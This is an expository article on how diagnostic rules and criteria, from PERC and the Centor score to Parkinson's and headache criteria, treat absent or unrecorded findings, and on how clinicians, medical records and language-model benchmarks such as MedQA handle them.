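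In *Effect of the Pulmonary Embolism Rule-Out Criteria on Subsequent Thromboembolic Events* (2018), doctors withheld tests because of PERC, which nobody in the previous study did. Fourteen French emergency departments used PERC for one period and their usual approach for another, in random order, on a total of 1,916 low-suspicion patients. Over three months, one missed embolism was discovered in the PERC group and none in the comparison group. In the PERC group, 13% of patients had a CT scan, compared with 23% in the comparison group. Doctors also diagnosed fewer embolisms at the first visit with PERC (14 versus 26). That difference may be due to chance, or some of the extra scans in the comparison group may have found clots that would never have caused trouble.

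The American College of Cardiology's *First AHA/ACC acute pulmonary embolism guideline* (2026) announced joint recommendations with the American Heart Association on February 19. Creager's table of decision rules retains PERC, with the 15% condition, but the numbered recommendations on clinical assessment favor D-dimer with adjusted thresholds. For patients over 50, one adjustment sets the threshold in micrograms per liter at ten times the patient's age, which gives 580 for the man with chest pain instead of the standard 500. Another, called YEARS, uses three findings: signs of a clot in a leg, coughing up blood, and embolism as the most likely diagnosis. The threshold is 1,000 if all three are absent and 500 if any is present. If the man has none of them and his D-dimer is 800, YEARS would rule out an embolism, but he would need a scan under the age adjustment. The absent findings raise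 the threshold for the blood test but don't rule out an embolism by themselves.

A patient passes an "all" rule only if all eight items are known to be negative. A single positive item means failure, even if the other seven are unknown. If seven items are negative but nobody has asked a woman whether she takes estrogen, the doctor must ask her or order the D-dimer. The 2008 study provides no evidence on patients with unknown items, because its electronic form rejected incomplete entries.

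The wording of PERC also makes it easy to reverse an item's meaning. Kline and colleagues phrase the items as questions to be answered "no", whereas Creager's table lists conditions to meet, such as "no hemoptysis" (no coughing up of blood), so a "PERC-negative" patient "meets all criteria". Small changes in the cutoffs can also change the result. *Recent advances in understanding, diagnosing and treating venous thrombosis* gives the age item as "over 50 years", so a patient who is exactly 50 passes that version but fails the original.

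Two well-known rules let doctors skip imaging an injury when specified warning signs are absent. NEXUS, for neck injuries, requires no tenderness over the midline of the neck, no focal neurological deficit, normal alertness, no intoxication and no other injury painful enough to distract the patient. The last three criteria make the absence of tenderness more reliable, since a drunk patient who feels no pain may still have an injured neck. When Hoffman and colleagues tested NEXUS on 34,069 patients in 2000, it missed 8 of 818 injuries, but its specificity was only 13%. Under the Ottawa ankle rules, a patient doesn't need an X-ray if they have no tenderness at specified points on the ankle bones and can take four steps. The rules' developers left out patients under 18, whose growing bones can break in different ways, so later researchers had to test the rules separately in children.

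### Absence that earns a point

In a patient with a sore throat, the absence of a cough favors streptococcal infection over a cold. The Centor score, from 1981, gives an adult one point each for pus on the tonsils, swollen and tender lymph nodes at the front of the neck, fever, and no cough. According to *Diagnostic Methods, Clinical Guidelines, and Antibiotic Treatment for Group A Streptococcal Pharyngitis*, 56% of the patients with four points in the original sample had a positive throat culture, compared with 2.5% of those with zero.

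Each item in the Centor score counts equally, and none is essential. A patient with a cough can still score three, and *Comparison of Centor and McIsaac scores in primary care* gives the probability of streptococcal infection at that score as 30–34% in the original study.

A program that gives no points for missing information in effect treats three of the items, such as fever, as absent when they are unrecorded, but treats an unrecorded cough as present. A program that treats every unrecorded finding as absent makes the opposite mistake with cough, adding a point when no one has established that the patient isn't coughing.

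In *What is important to the GP in recognizing acute appendicitis in children*, Blok, Berger and colleagues (2023) asked 22 Dutch general practitioners what they would record about a child with suspected appendicitis. The doctors agreed on a final list of 66 features, but they agreed on only 20 that they should record when negative.

When the notes leave out some findings, a range is more accurate than a single score. Suppose the notes on a 30-year-old mention fever and pus on the tonsils, but not cough or lymph nodes. The score is then between 2 and 4. Guidelines advise against a streptococcal test below 3 points on a closely related score, according to *Use of the McIsaac Score to Predict Group A Streptococcal Pharyngitis*, so the missing items decide whether this patient gets one. If the notes recorded a cough and normal lymph nodes, the score would be exactly 2. The missing information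 is harder to collect by telephone, because a doctor normally has to look at the tonsils and feel the neck, and patients who examine themselves may report too much or too little.

The related McIsaac score adds a point for patients aged 3 to 14 and subtracts one for those aged 45 or over. *Centor scores associated poorly with rapid antigen test findings in children* wrongly adds a point for the older group, which would put a 50-year-old two points too high. The study mainly concerns the use of Centor in children, although its developers designed it for adults. In children with sore throats, the score poorly predicted the results of a rapid streptococcal test.

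The probability implied by a given score also varies among groups of adults, because the score doesn't account for how common streptococcal infection is. *Optimal management of adults with pharyngitis* reports that where 10% of patients have a streptococcal infection, the probability is 41% with all four features. This corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 6.3, which gives the original 56% if about 17% of patients are infected. Among adults with sore throats, the share with a streptococcal infection varies from 5% to 26%, and across that range the probability with all four features would vary from 25% to 69%.

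### Vetoes and red flags in Parkinson's disease

Some absences count against a diagnosis so strongly that no supporting evidence can outweigh them. The International Parkinson and Movement Disorder Society built its criteria for Parkinson's disease around such vetoes and added weaker objections that supporting evidence can offset. Postuma, Berg and colleagues (2015), in *MDS Clinical Diagnostic Criteria for Parkinson's Disease*, set out the procedure. The doctor first establishes parkinsonism, which means slow movements that get smaller or slower with repetition, together with stiffness or a tremor at rest. Several diseases cause parkinsonism, so the doctor then works through three lists:

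- nine absolute exclusion criteria, any one of which rules out Parkinson's disease
- ten red flags, which suggest another disease
- four supportive criteria, which favor Parkinson's disease

If R is the number of red flags and S the number of supportive criteria, the two grades of diagnosis are:

Clinically established: no exclusion criterion, R = 0 and S ≥ 2

Clinically probable: no exclusion criterion, R ≤ 2 and S ≥ R

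A patient with a tremor at rest and a dramatic improvement on medication meets two supportive criteria. If the patient also fell repeatedly because of poor balance in the first three years, that counts as one red flag and lowers the diagnosis from established to probable. The diagnosis stays probable with a second red flag, but a third would be too many for a probable diagnosis, even with four supportive criteria.

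The medication is levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, the chemical messenger that patients with Parkinson's disease lack. A patient's response can count for the diagnosis, against it, or not at all:

| Response to levodopa | Effect on the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Dramatic improvement | One supportive criterion |
| Modest improvement | None |
| No observable improvement on at least 600 mg a day, in disease of at least moderate severity | Excludes Parkinson's disease |
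| No improvement on a lower dose | None |
| No treatment yet | None |

The last three rows all describe patients in whom nobody has seen a benefit, but only patients in the first of those three rows have had an adequate trial of the drug.

Similarly, a normal scan of the brain's dopamine system rules out the disease, but the criterion does not apply if nobody has ordered the scan. The task force adds that doctors need not order one. Doctors also do not need to wait for a criterion's time limit to pass before making the diagnosis. For example, a particular kind of dementia in the first five years rules out the disease, but a patient who has been ill for four years without it can already receive the diagnosis.

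An unknown exclusion criterion therefore does not prevent the diagnosis, whereas an unknown item in PERC prevents the doctor from ruling out an embolism. Both choices make sense because a false pass on PERC can send someone home with a clot, while requiring doctors to check every exclusion criterion would make early Parkinson's disease almost impossible to diagnose. A supportive criterion that nobody has tested, such as loss of smell, does not count toward the diagnosis.

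The drawback is that some patients meet the criteria because nobody has run the test that would have excluded them. *Utility of the new Movement Disorder Society clinical diagnostic criteria* applied the criteria to a large cohort of people with a recent diagnosis. Of the 165 patients whom the criteria classified as not having Parkinson's disease, 149 met at least one absolute exclusion criterion. But about 10% of the cohort were untreated, and the average daily dose was equivalent to 294 mg of levodopa, about half of what the levodopa exclusion criterion requires. For most of the cohort, that criterion probably could not have been applied.

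Two of the red flags are themselves absences. One is a complete lack of progression over five years, which the doctor must have observed rather than the patient recalled. The other is the absence, after five years, of every common symptom unrelated to movement, such as poor sleep, constipation, loss of smell and depression. Having any one of these symptoms cancels the red flag. Postuma and colleagues included it mainly to identify conditions that only look like parkinsonism, such as essential tremor. Other red flags suggest a specific alternative diagnosis. For example, severe failure of blood pressure or bladder control in the first five years points to multiple system atrophy, a faster-moving disease that can begin in much the same way.

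The task force intended each exclusion criterion to occur in fewer than 3% of people who have Parkinson's disease. Fox, Luca and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the 2015 MDS diagnostic criteria for Parkinson disease*, checked this against 28 studies with diagnoses confirmed at autopsy. Lack of response to levodopa met this target, occurring in 1.7% of 247 patients with Parkinson's disease. It occurred in 29% of 27 patients with multiple system atrophy and 75% of 16 with progressive supranuclear palsy, two rival diagnoses. On these figures, a lack of response favors progressive supranuclear palsy over Parkinson's disease by 44 to 1, and multiple system atrophy over Parkinson's disease by 17 to 1. A response is much weaker evidence for Parkinson's disease, favoring it over multiple system atrophy by only 1.4 to 1. The samples of the rival diseases are small, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

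Other criteria did less well. Difficulty moving the eyes up or down appeared in 6.8% of 146 patients with Parkinson's disease, more than twice the intended limit. The original criterion concerns downward movement, but the records did not give the direction. Fox and colleagues warn that doctors examine and record eye movements carefully when they suspect supranuclear palsy, but less often when a patient seems to have ordinary Parkinson's disease. Some of the apparent absences are therefore cases where the records did not mention eye movements, and the true rate in Parkinson's disease may be higher. Fox and colleagues found no autopsy data for the red flag about missing non-movement symptoms.

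The full criteria for probable disease agreed with the autopsy in 92.5% of cases when researchers applied them to the last records before death, and in 89.5% at the first assessment. Fox and colleagues call on the society to refine individual items, but the 2015 criteria were still current when their review appeared in December 2025.

The criteria also allow exceptions. Needing a wheelchair within five years is a red flag unless the cause is a spinal injury. A doctor may override any criterion if an unrelated condition clearly explains the finding, so a computer that only checks for the listed findings would exclude some patients whom the criteria include.

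### Migraine and tension-type headache

Migraine and tension-type headache have no blood test or scan to separate them. The *International Classification of Headache Disorders*, whose third edition (ICHD-3) appeared in 2018, defines each largely by what the other lacks. These are its main criteria for migraine without aura and for episodic tension-type headache:

| | Migraine | Tension-type headache |
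|---|---|---|
| Attacks | At least 5, lasting 4–72 hours | At least 10, lasting 30 minutes to 7 days |
| Pain: at least two of four | One-sided; pulsating; moderate or severe; worse with routine activity | On both sides; pressing or tightening; mild or moderate; not worse with routine activity |
| Other symptoms | Nausea or vomiting, or sensitivity to both light and sound | No nausea or vomiting, and sensitivity to light or sound but not both, or to neither |

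The pain criteria for migraine and tension-type headache can overlap. A one-sided, pulsating headache of moderate intensity that does not get worse with climbing stairs has three of the migraine features and two of the tension-type features, so it meets the pain requirement for both.

The last row does not overlap. Let N stand for nausea or vomiting, L for sensitivity to light and S for sensitivity to sound. Then

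Migraine: N or (L and S)

Tension-type headache: not N, and not (L and S)

The second condition is the exact negation of the first, so every headache with known symptoms meets exactly one of them. Absent symptoms matter as much as present ones here, because a clinician cannot definitely diagnose episodic tension-type headache without confirming that the patient has no nausea.

Suppose the one-sided, pulsating headache comes with no nausea and no sensitivity to light or sound, lasts five hours and has happened a dozen times. It meets all the requirements for tension-type headache. It also meets all but one of the requirements for migraine, which would make it probable migraine under ICHD-3. A definite diagnosis takes precedence over a probable one, so ICHD-3 classifies it as tension-type headache, although most people would think of migraine first.

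Whether an unknown finding matters depends on the other findings. If the patient has nausea, nobody needs to ask about light or sound, because the migraine condition is already met. If there is no nausea but light is painful, the diagnosis depends on sensitivity to sound, and neither diagnosis can be made until someone asks about it. If there is no nausea and light is not painful, sensitivity to sound doesn't matter.

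Nausea distinguishes migraine from tension-type headache less clearly when the headaches are not episodic. For chronic tension-type headache, which occurs on 15 or more days a month, ICHD-3 allows mild nausea as long as the patient has no sensitivity to light or sound. A patient with this nausea also meets the symptom requirement for migraine. Treatment can also obscure the difference. An effective drug taken in the first half hour of a migraine can prevent nausea, and the absence of nausea then reflects the drug more than the type of headache.

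### "Not better explained by another disorder"

Both sets of headache criteria end by requiring that no other ICHD-3 diagnosis account for the headache better. DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, has many similar clauses. Such a clause rules out a diagnosis if another explains the symptoms better, and it doesn't set a fixed list of alternatives to compare.

A 70-year-old with a dozen new headaches that press on both sides of the head without nausea could meet every requirement for tension-type headache except the final clause, and have giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can lead to blindness. The pain criteria would not reveal it, so the doctor has to think of the disease and then ask about scalp tenderness and jaw pain when chewing, or order a blood test for inflammation. The final clause makes that search part of the definition but doesn't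 specify how far it should go.

DSM-5 uses several kinds of exclusion clause. For major depressive disorder, the symptoms must not be caused by a medical condition, drugs or alcohol. For panic disorder, clinicians must compare diagnoses to check that another mental disorder doesn't explain the attacks better, as social anxiety disorder would if they came only in feared social situations. Major depressive disorder also requires that the patient has never had a manic or hypomanic episode, a period of abnormally high mood and energy, because such an episode usually points to bipolar disorder.

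That exclusion covers the patient's whole lifetime, but doctors often see patients only when they are depressed. Patients may not remember a hypomanic episode or may not regard it as an illness. If nobody has asked about past episodes, the notes don't mention mania, and the criteria can appear to be met when an essential one is unknown. DSM-5 lets clinicians mark a diagnosis as provisional when they lack information but strongly expect the patient to meet the full criteria.

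Adding or removing an exclusion changes who qualifies for a diagnosis. Under DSM-IV, a doctor would usually not diagnose major depression in the first two months after the death of a loved one, unless the patient had certain severe symptoms. DSM-5 dropped that exclusion in 2013, so a recently bereaved person who met the other criteria could be diagnosed without having those severe symptoms.

The Parkinson's criteria contain an open clause of this kind too. Their ninth exclusion criterion applies if a documented alternative cause plausibly explains the symptoms, or if the expert thinks another syndrome is more likely. The second half in effect relies on the doctor's own diagnosis. This makes the criteria more accurate when experts use them, but two doctors with identical findings can disagree about whether the patient meets the ninth criterion.

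### Diagnoses of exclusion

In a diagnosis of exclusion, the open-ended clause is most of the definition. The patient has certain symptoms, and doctors settle on the diagnosis after ruling out everything else that could cause them:

diagnosis X = symptoms, and not A, and not B, and not C, ...

The list of diseases to exclude has no fixed end, and a patient with a disease nobody has thought of is classified as X. Long searches also produce false positives. If a patient with none of the listed diseases has ten independent tests, each with a specificity of 95%, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Each false positive can lead to more tests and further delay the diagnosis. Some diagnoses still rely on exclusion. To diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs, doctors must exclude known causes such as connective tissue disease and certain drugs,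 since "idiopathic" means that no cause is known.

Irritable bowel syndrome, which causes abdominal pain and altered bowel habits without visible damage to the bowel, used to be a standard example of a diagnosis of exclusion. Many doctors diagnosed it only after a series of normal tests. Expert groups gradually replaced this approach with positive criteria, which are based on the symptoms a patient has. The Rome IV criteria of 2016 require abdominal pain averaging at least one day a week over the past three months, with at least two of three features: a link with bowel movements, a change in their frequency, and a change in the form of the stool. The symptoms must have begun at least six months before the diagnosis.

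Begtrup and colleagues tested the change in a Danish trial published in 2013. They randomly assigned 302 primary care patients aged 18 to 50 to either a diagnosis based on symptoms and a few blood tests or a longer series of tests that included stool tests and an examination of the lower bowel. After a year, quality of life was no worse in the group with fewer tests, costs were lower, and no patient in either group had been found to have bowel cancer, inflammatory bowel disease or celiac disease.

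The trial excluded patients with alarm features such as bleeding, weight loss or a family history of bowel cancer, so it doesn't justify skipping tests in those patients or in people over 50. The diagnosis still uses absent findings, but in a different way, because the doctor counts positive features and checks that a short list of alarm features is negative, as in PERC. If nobody has asked about bleeding, the doctor has to ask before making the diagnosis. The American College of Gastroenterology, which recommended a positive strategy in 2021, still advises blood tests for celiac disease in patients with diarrhea, because its symptoms can be indistinguishable from those of irritable bowel syndrome.

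The criteria for functional neurological disorder changed in a similar way. Patients have weakness, seizures or other symptoms that come from how the nervous system functions rather than from a lesion. DSM-IV called it conversion disorder and required that no medical condition fully explain the symptom after appropriate investigation. DSM-5 requires clinical findings that are incompatible with recognized neurological disease. One example is Hoover's sign, in which the patient cannot push a leg down on request, but the same leg pushes down with normal strength when the patient lifts the other one against resistance. This shows that the nerves and muscles can produce the movement, which a normal brain scan cannot show.

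One reason for the old approach was the fear of missing a disease. A 2005 review of follow-up studies by Stone and colleagues found that the share of patients whose symptoms later proved to have another explanation fell from 29% in the 1950s to about 4% from the 1970s onward. The decline came long before DSM-5, so the new criteria cannot have caused it. Better-designed studies may account for much of it. Still, a rate of 4% made it hard to argue that every patient needed an exhaustive search.

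Positive signs can also mislead. Pain can make a patient push with less than the leg's full strength when asked, which may imitate Hoover's sign. DSM-5 therefore still requires that no other disorder explain the symptom better. This requirement applies to each symptom separately, so a patient with multiple sclerosis can also have functional weakness. Hoover's sign in the left leg is good evidence that the weakness in that leg is functional, but it does not exclude multiple sclerosis as the cause of the patient's blurred vision.

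## What physicians, records and exam questions do with absent findings

Guideline rules about absent findings only work if a physician asks about those findings, gives them weight and writes them down. Language models also depend on physicians, because they learn about disease from textbooks, case reports, exam questions and sometimes hospital notes. If physicians neglect absent findings or leave them out, a model that learns from their writing may do the same.

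### Normal findings in patients with a cough

Pneumonia is a good disease for studying how doctors use absent findings, because a physical examination can make the diagnosis less likely but cannot confirm it. *Does this patient have community-acquired pneumonia?* (1997), a review of published studies, concluded that no symptom or sign, alone or in combination, was enough to establish the diagnosis. Some of the studies found pneumonia much less likely in patients whose vital signs, such as pulse and temperature, were all normal.

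*Physicians' Misunderstanding of Normal Findings* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 1983) examined whether clinicians used normal findings in patients with an acute cough. Earlier research had shown that a normal test result can be very valuable in a differential diagnosis, and the study extended this idea to symptoms and signs. Normal findings helped predict who would have pneumonia on an X-ray (p below 0.001), and they provided information that the abnormal findings did not. The clinicians' management depended on the abnormal findings (p below 0.001) but had no detectable relation to the normal ones (p above 0.75).

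A p-value is the probability of seeing a relation at least as strong as the observed one if none existed. A value above 0.75 therefore gives no evidence that the clinicians used normal findings, though it does not rule out a small effect.

Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead suggest several causes. People may have trouble thinking about absent problems, patients naturally emphasize what is wrong with them, and the terminology of epidemiology is confusing. To weigh an absent finding, for example, a doctor must first subtract the finding's sensitivity from 100%.

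The same two researchers had earlier reached a more favorable result in *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 2009, a reprint of their 1981 study). Physicians treating possible pneumonia at an outpatient clinic overestimated its probability, but they were sensitive to differences in the predictive value of both present and absent symptoms, and they seemed to take proper account of how common the disease was.

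The two results can both be right, because the 1981 study was about probability judgments and the 1983 study was about management. A doctor can lower a probability estimate without managing the patient differently. In *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment*, Christensen-Szalanski found that most physicians seemed to have a cutoff probability above which they acted as though the patient had pneumonia, and that this cutoff varied a good deal between physicians.

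Suppose a doctor orders an X-ray when the probability of pneumonia is above 20%, and a patient starts at 10%. An abnormal finding with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises the probability to 31%, so the patient gets an X-ray. A normal finding with a likelihood ratio of 0.4 lowers it to 4%, and the patient still doesn't get one. The doctor has used both findings correctly, but only the abnormal one has changed the decision.

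This is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If the patient has both findings, the probability is 15%, and the normal finding cancels the effect of the X-ray. Normal findings should therefore have made some difference in patients with mixed results. Another possibility is that the physicians knew which absences counted most but gave too little weight to all of them. That would fit the 1981 result, which concerns relative differences, and would make an effect on management harder to detect.

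### The feature-positive effect

Psychologists had already found a similar asymmetry in pigeons. In experiments that Herbert Jenkins and Robert Sainsbury first described in 1967, a pigeon saw one of two displays at a time, such as a plain lighted key and the same key with a small extra mark. Pecking at one display brought food and pecking at the other brought nothing, so the bird had to learn when to peck. The mark was on the display that brought food for some birds and on the other display for the rest.

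Sainsbury (1969), in *The Role of Distinguishing Features in Discrimination Learning*, reports that the birds learned the task only when the mark was on the rewarded display, although it is equally informative on the unrewarded one. Psychologists call this the feature-positive effect.

One explanation is that the bird pecks at whichever part of a display is more often followed by food. When the mark signals food, pecking at the mark always brings food, while pecking at the plain part of the key brings food on only some trials. The bird comes to peck at the mark and stops pecking when the mark is absent. When the mark signals no food, the bird learns to avoid it and peck at the plain part. Because the plain part appears on both displays, the bird keeps pecking at both.

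The effect has limits. Pigeons showed it when the mark covered 0.5% of the display, but the difference reversed when the mark covered 7%.

People show the effect too. Tufts University's *CONCEPTS* describes a class exercise in which students see pairs of numbers, choose the "correct" one and receive immediate feedback. The vast majority work out the rule within ten trials when the correct one has a certain feature, but hardly anyone does so within 20 when the correct one lacks it.

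The feature-positive effect concerns the discovery of a rule, so it applies only loosely to medicine. A student who learned only from cases might be slow to notice that people with strep throat tend not to cough, but textbooks state that rule, and the Centor score lists the absence of cough as an item to check. The effect therefore can't fully explain why clinicians would ignore a normal finding whose meaning they already knew.

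### Estimates after a negative test

A negative test result is harder to overlook than a missing symptom, because someone ordered the test and is waiting for the result. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, surveyed 553 American primary care practitioners, mostly doctors, with some nurse practitioners and physician assistants. For each case, the practitioners estimated the probability of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. Dividing a practitioner's posttest odds by their pretest odds gave the likelihood ratio they had implicitly applied. Researchers later gave the same cases to GPT-4.

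The table shows the median answers for negative results, with the values from published evidence in brackets.

| Disease and test | Before the test | After a negative result | Negative likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 80% (25–42%) | 50% (10–19%) | 0.3 (0.3) |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 5% (below 0.05%) | 1.0 (0.05–0.24) |
| Poor blood supply to the heart, exercise test | 10% (1–4.4%) | 5% (0.43–2.5%) | 0.6 (0.5–0.6) |
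| Urinary infection, urine culture | 20% (0–1%) | 5% (0–0.11%) | 0.1 (0.1) |

All four estimates after a negative result were too high, mostly because the practitioners' starting estimates were too high. For pneumonia, the correct likelihood ratio would lower their starting estimate of 80% only to 57%, so the typical answer of 50% gave the negative X-ray slightly too much weight. Because they started so high, 72.5% of the practitioners would still have prescribed antibiotics after a negative X-ray.

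The mammogram is the exception. The median practitioner did not lower the probability of breast cancer after a negative mammogram, and at least a quarter of the doctors in training raised it. Part of this may come from the answer scale, since a person who starts at 1% needs a fraction of a percent to go lower. The scale does not explain the answers of those who started at 5% or 10%, or of those who raised their estimate.

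Positive results caused larger errors. A positive exercise test should multiply the odds of heart disease by 2.0 to 2.7, but the median practitioner multiplied them by 21. The multiplier was also too high for positive mammograms and chest X-rays. These practitioners overreacted to the presence of a finding in three of the four cases and clearly underreacted to its absence in only one.

However, the ratios varied widely around the medians. For a negative chest X-ray, the middle half of the doctors in training applied ratios between 0.12 and 0.67. If the chance of pneumonia was 80% before the X-ray, a ratio of 0.12 would lower it to 32%, and a ratio of 0.67 would lower it to 73%.

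Morgan and colleagues also asked about an imaginary test with a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 95%, for a disease that affects one person in 1,000. The test never misses a case, so a person with a negative result has no chance of having the disease, but the median answer was 5%. Many respondents may have subtracted the specificity from 100, which gives the share of healthy people who test positive, not the chance of disease after a negative result.

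*Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* (Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues, 2024) adapted the survey for 414 family physicians in Istanbul. The median estimate for breast cancer again stayed at 10% after a negative mammogram. The median estimates for cervical cancer after a negative smear test and colorectal cancer after a negative stool test both stayed at 5%.

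Its results for infections are harder to interpret. The physicians put the chance of COVID-19 at 80% before a PCR test and 50% after a negative one, while the study treated 0.04% as the correct figure after a negative test. The study's own pretest probability was about half, so a negative result could lower it to 0.04% only if the test missed fewer than one infection in 1,000, which is implausible for a nose or throat swab. The physicians' 50% may well have been too high, but probably not by a factor of more than 1,000.

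Doctors may judge the importance of a symptom or sign mainly by what it means when it is present. Soltani and colleagues asked 75 physicians to weigh 18 findings for heart failure, and the physicians ranked alveolar edema (fluid in the air sacs of the lungs) highest. Only 6% of patients with heart failure have it, and its absence is very weak evidence against the diagnosis (likelihood ratio 0.95). The physicians ranked breathlessness on exertion 15th, although its absence is much stronger evidence. But they could give only one weight per finding, so they may have known this and been unable to express it.

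### What medical records leave out

Laboratories report negative results as well as positive ones, but the absence of a symptom gets into the record only if the doctor writes it down. Blok and colleagues consulted general practitioners about suspected appendicitis in children. All the practitioners wanted the notes to mention vomiting, diarrhea and constipation when a child had them, but they did not agree that the notes should mention their absence. For fever, 96% wanted its absence recorded as well.

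Real notes contain less than these doctors considered necessary. *Appendicitis in children with acute abdominal pain in primary care* (2021) used the records of 5,691 Dutch children. The most useful absent finding was tenderness in the lower right abdomen. Its absence had a likelihood ratio of 0.08 and lowered the probability of appendicitis to 0.6%. Yet only 55% of the records included whether the child had this tenderness.

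A second set of records makes it possible to estimate which children the notes leave out. Blok, Nikkels and colleagues (2022), in *Added value of CRP to clinical features when assessing appendicitis in children*, studied 1,076 children with abdominal pain whose doctors had ordered a blood test for inflammation. Coders read the notes and marked each finding as present, absent or not recorded. Of these children, 70 (6.5%) had appendicitis. The published counts give the number of children in each group, with the share who had appendicitis in brackets:

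| Finding | Present | Absent | Not recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nausea or vomiting | 384 (12.0%) | 191 (4.2%) | 501 (3.2%) |
| Tenderness in the lower right abdomen | 415 (10.4%) | 284 (3.5%) | 377 (4.5%) |
| Signs of an irritated abdominal lining | 193 (20.7%) | 532 (3.9%) | 351 (2.6%) |
| Raised temperature | 227 (15.0%) | 491 (4.5%) | 358 (3.9%) |

Doctors record positive findings more readily if they are more likely to note a finding when a child has it than to note its absence when a child does not. The first two columns alone do not show this, because the counts also depend on how common each finding is. Doctors recorded nausea or vomiting as present twice as often as absent, but they recorded signs of an irritated abdominal lining as absent almost three times as often as present, because few children have those signs.

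The last column helps to estimate this. For every finding, the children with no entry had appendicitis about as often as those in whom it was absent, and far less often than those in whom it was present. Most of the missing entries therefore probably stand for absent findings. Let w be the share of children with no entry for tenderness who in fact had it. If these children had the same risks as the others with and without tenderness, then

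4.5% = w × 10.4% + (1 − w) × 3.5%

This gives a w of about 14%, or 54 of the 377 children. On that estimate, doctors recorded tenderness in almost nine out of ten children who had it, but recorded its absence in fewer than half of those without it.

The estimate is rough because it depends on 17 cases of appendicitis among the children with no entry and 10 among those without tenderness. It also assumes that a missing entry carries no other information about the child. That assumption fails for the other three findings, where appendicitis was even less common among the children with no entry than among those in whom the finding was absent. Doctors may have asked fewer questions about children who looked well.

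Software can exploit this habit by counting every missing entry as an absence. Blok, Nikkels and colleagues tried this in a model that predicted appendicitis from symptoms and signs. When they counted missing entries as absent, the model gave a child with appendicitis a higher risk than a child without it 84% of the time. The figure was 82% when they estimated the missing entries statistically, a difference that could be due to chance. *Data-Driven Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis Using Belief Rule Base* similarly assumes that doctors leave harmless features out of ultrasound reports on purpose because they consider them irrelevant, and calls this assumption "benign by default".

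Such a rule can work on average and still be wrong about individual patients. Of the 70 children with appendicitis, 17 had no entry for tenderness, and the rule would count the missing entry as evidence against the disease in all 17.

A language model trained on doctors' notes can learn from a recorded absence, such as "no vomiting", as it would from any other finding, but it cannot learn from an absence the doctor left out. The notes will therefore give the model too few examples of patients who lack a finding, and the shortage will be greatest for absences that doctors consider too ordinary to mention.

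### How far word counts get on exam questions

Examiners have more reason than busy doctors to include negatives, since a symptom the patient denies can rule out a wrong answer. MedQA, a widely used benchmark, consists of multiple-choice questions in the style of the United States medical licensing examination. A high score on it could suggest that a model weighs absent findings well, unless the questions can be answered without them.

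Jia, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Clues*, built a program that answers diagnosis questions by counting words. They used 719 MedQA questions that ask for the most likely diagnosis from five options. For each question, GPT-4o picked out five clinical concepts, such as "double vision", and labeled each as present or negated. The program then counted how often each concept appeared within 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each diagnosis in Dolma. Dolma is the text collection that the Allen Institute for AI used to train the language model OLMo.

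The program assumes that the concepts are independent given the diagnosis. It therefore scores a diagnosis d by multiplying its pretest probability by the probability of each concept x given d. If C(d) is the number of times the diagnosis appears in the text, C(d, x) the number of times it appears near the concept, and N the size of the whole collection, the estimates are

P(d) ≈ C(d) / N

P(x given d) ≈ C(d, x) / C(d)

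Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. N is the same for every option, so it drops out. With k present concepts, the score is

S(d) = [sum over the present concepts of log(C(d, x) + 0.001)] − (k − 1) × log(C(d) + 0.001)

The 0.001 avoids the logarithm of zero when a diagnosis and a concept never appear together. The second term keeps common diagnoses from ranking first just because people write about them more. It contains k − 1 instead of k because the pretest probability cancels one of the k divisions by C(d). The formula leaves out negated concepts.

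In one question, a woman has double vision, a drooping eyelid and muscle weakness that gets worse with exercise. The correct answer is myasthenia gravis, a disease in which nerve signals fail to reach the muscles properly. With counts from RedPajama, another text collection, the program gives myasthenia gravis a score of −25.7 and the runner-up, the muscle disease polymyositis, −30.2. That difference corresponds to odds of almost 90 to 1. The rest of the woman's examination was normal, but the program never uses that information.

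The program got 46.7% of the questions right, compared with 44.1% for the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo, a difference that is not statistically significant. Guessing would get 20%. With RedPajama, the program scored 44.5%, compared with 47.0% for LLaMA 65B, a larger model whose training data RedPajama imitates.

The similar scores show that a score of this size is possible without using absent findings, but they do not show that OLMo works by counting words. OLMo chose the same answer as the program on only 38.3% of the questions, and both were right on 24.8%, slightly more than the 20.6% expected if their successes were unrelated.

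One of OLMo's answers does mention an absent finding. For a 70-year-old man with blood in his stool, OLMo chose diverticulosis (small pouches in the wall of the bowel), citing a colonoscopy three years earlier that had found no cancer. But the model gave its answer before this explanation, so the explanation does not show that the absent finding influenced the choice.

### Why so few negatives reached the program

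Only 16 of the 719 questions had a negated concept among the five that GPT-4o extracted. When Jia and colleagues removed the limit of five, the median rose to nine concepts per question, but only 44 questions had a negated one. These figures greatly understate how often the questions contain absent findings. Five of the six case descriptions that *Counting Clues* prints in full include an explicit denial or a normal result.

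The instructions to GPT-4o explain much of the gap. The model had to identify the most informative concepts and skip any term containing words such as "exam", "test", "lab" or "imaging", which would exclude many normal results. A long list of denials is also unlikely to include one of the five most informative concepts, even if the list as a whole matters.

In one question that the program got wrong, a five-year-old girl has early pubic hair, an ovarian mass and a high estrogen level. Her mother denies seven things, including fever, vaginal bleeding, medication use and a family history of early puberty, and the five concepts include none of them. The program chose congenital adrenal hyperplasia, an inherited hormone disorder, and ranked the correct answer, a granulosa cell tumor of the ovary, third. Ignoring the denials probably did not cause the mistake. They do little to separate the five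 answer options, and the program had both findings that point to the tumor, the ovarian mass and the high estrogen level.

Jia and colleagues also tried a version that rewards absence. For a negated concept, it replaces C(d, x) with

C(d) − C(d, x)

This is the number of times the diagnosis appears without the concept nearby. The results hardly changed, which Jia and colleagues attribute mainly to the small number of negated concepts. They also warn that a patient may have a finding even when the concept is missing from the nearby text, since the writer may have used a synonym or mentioned it further away.

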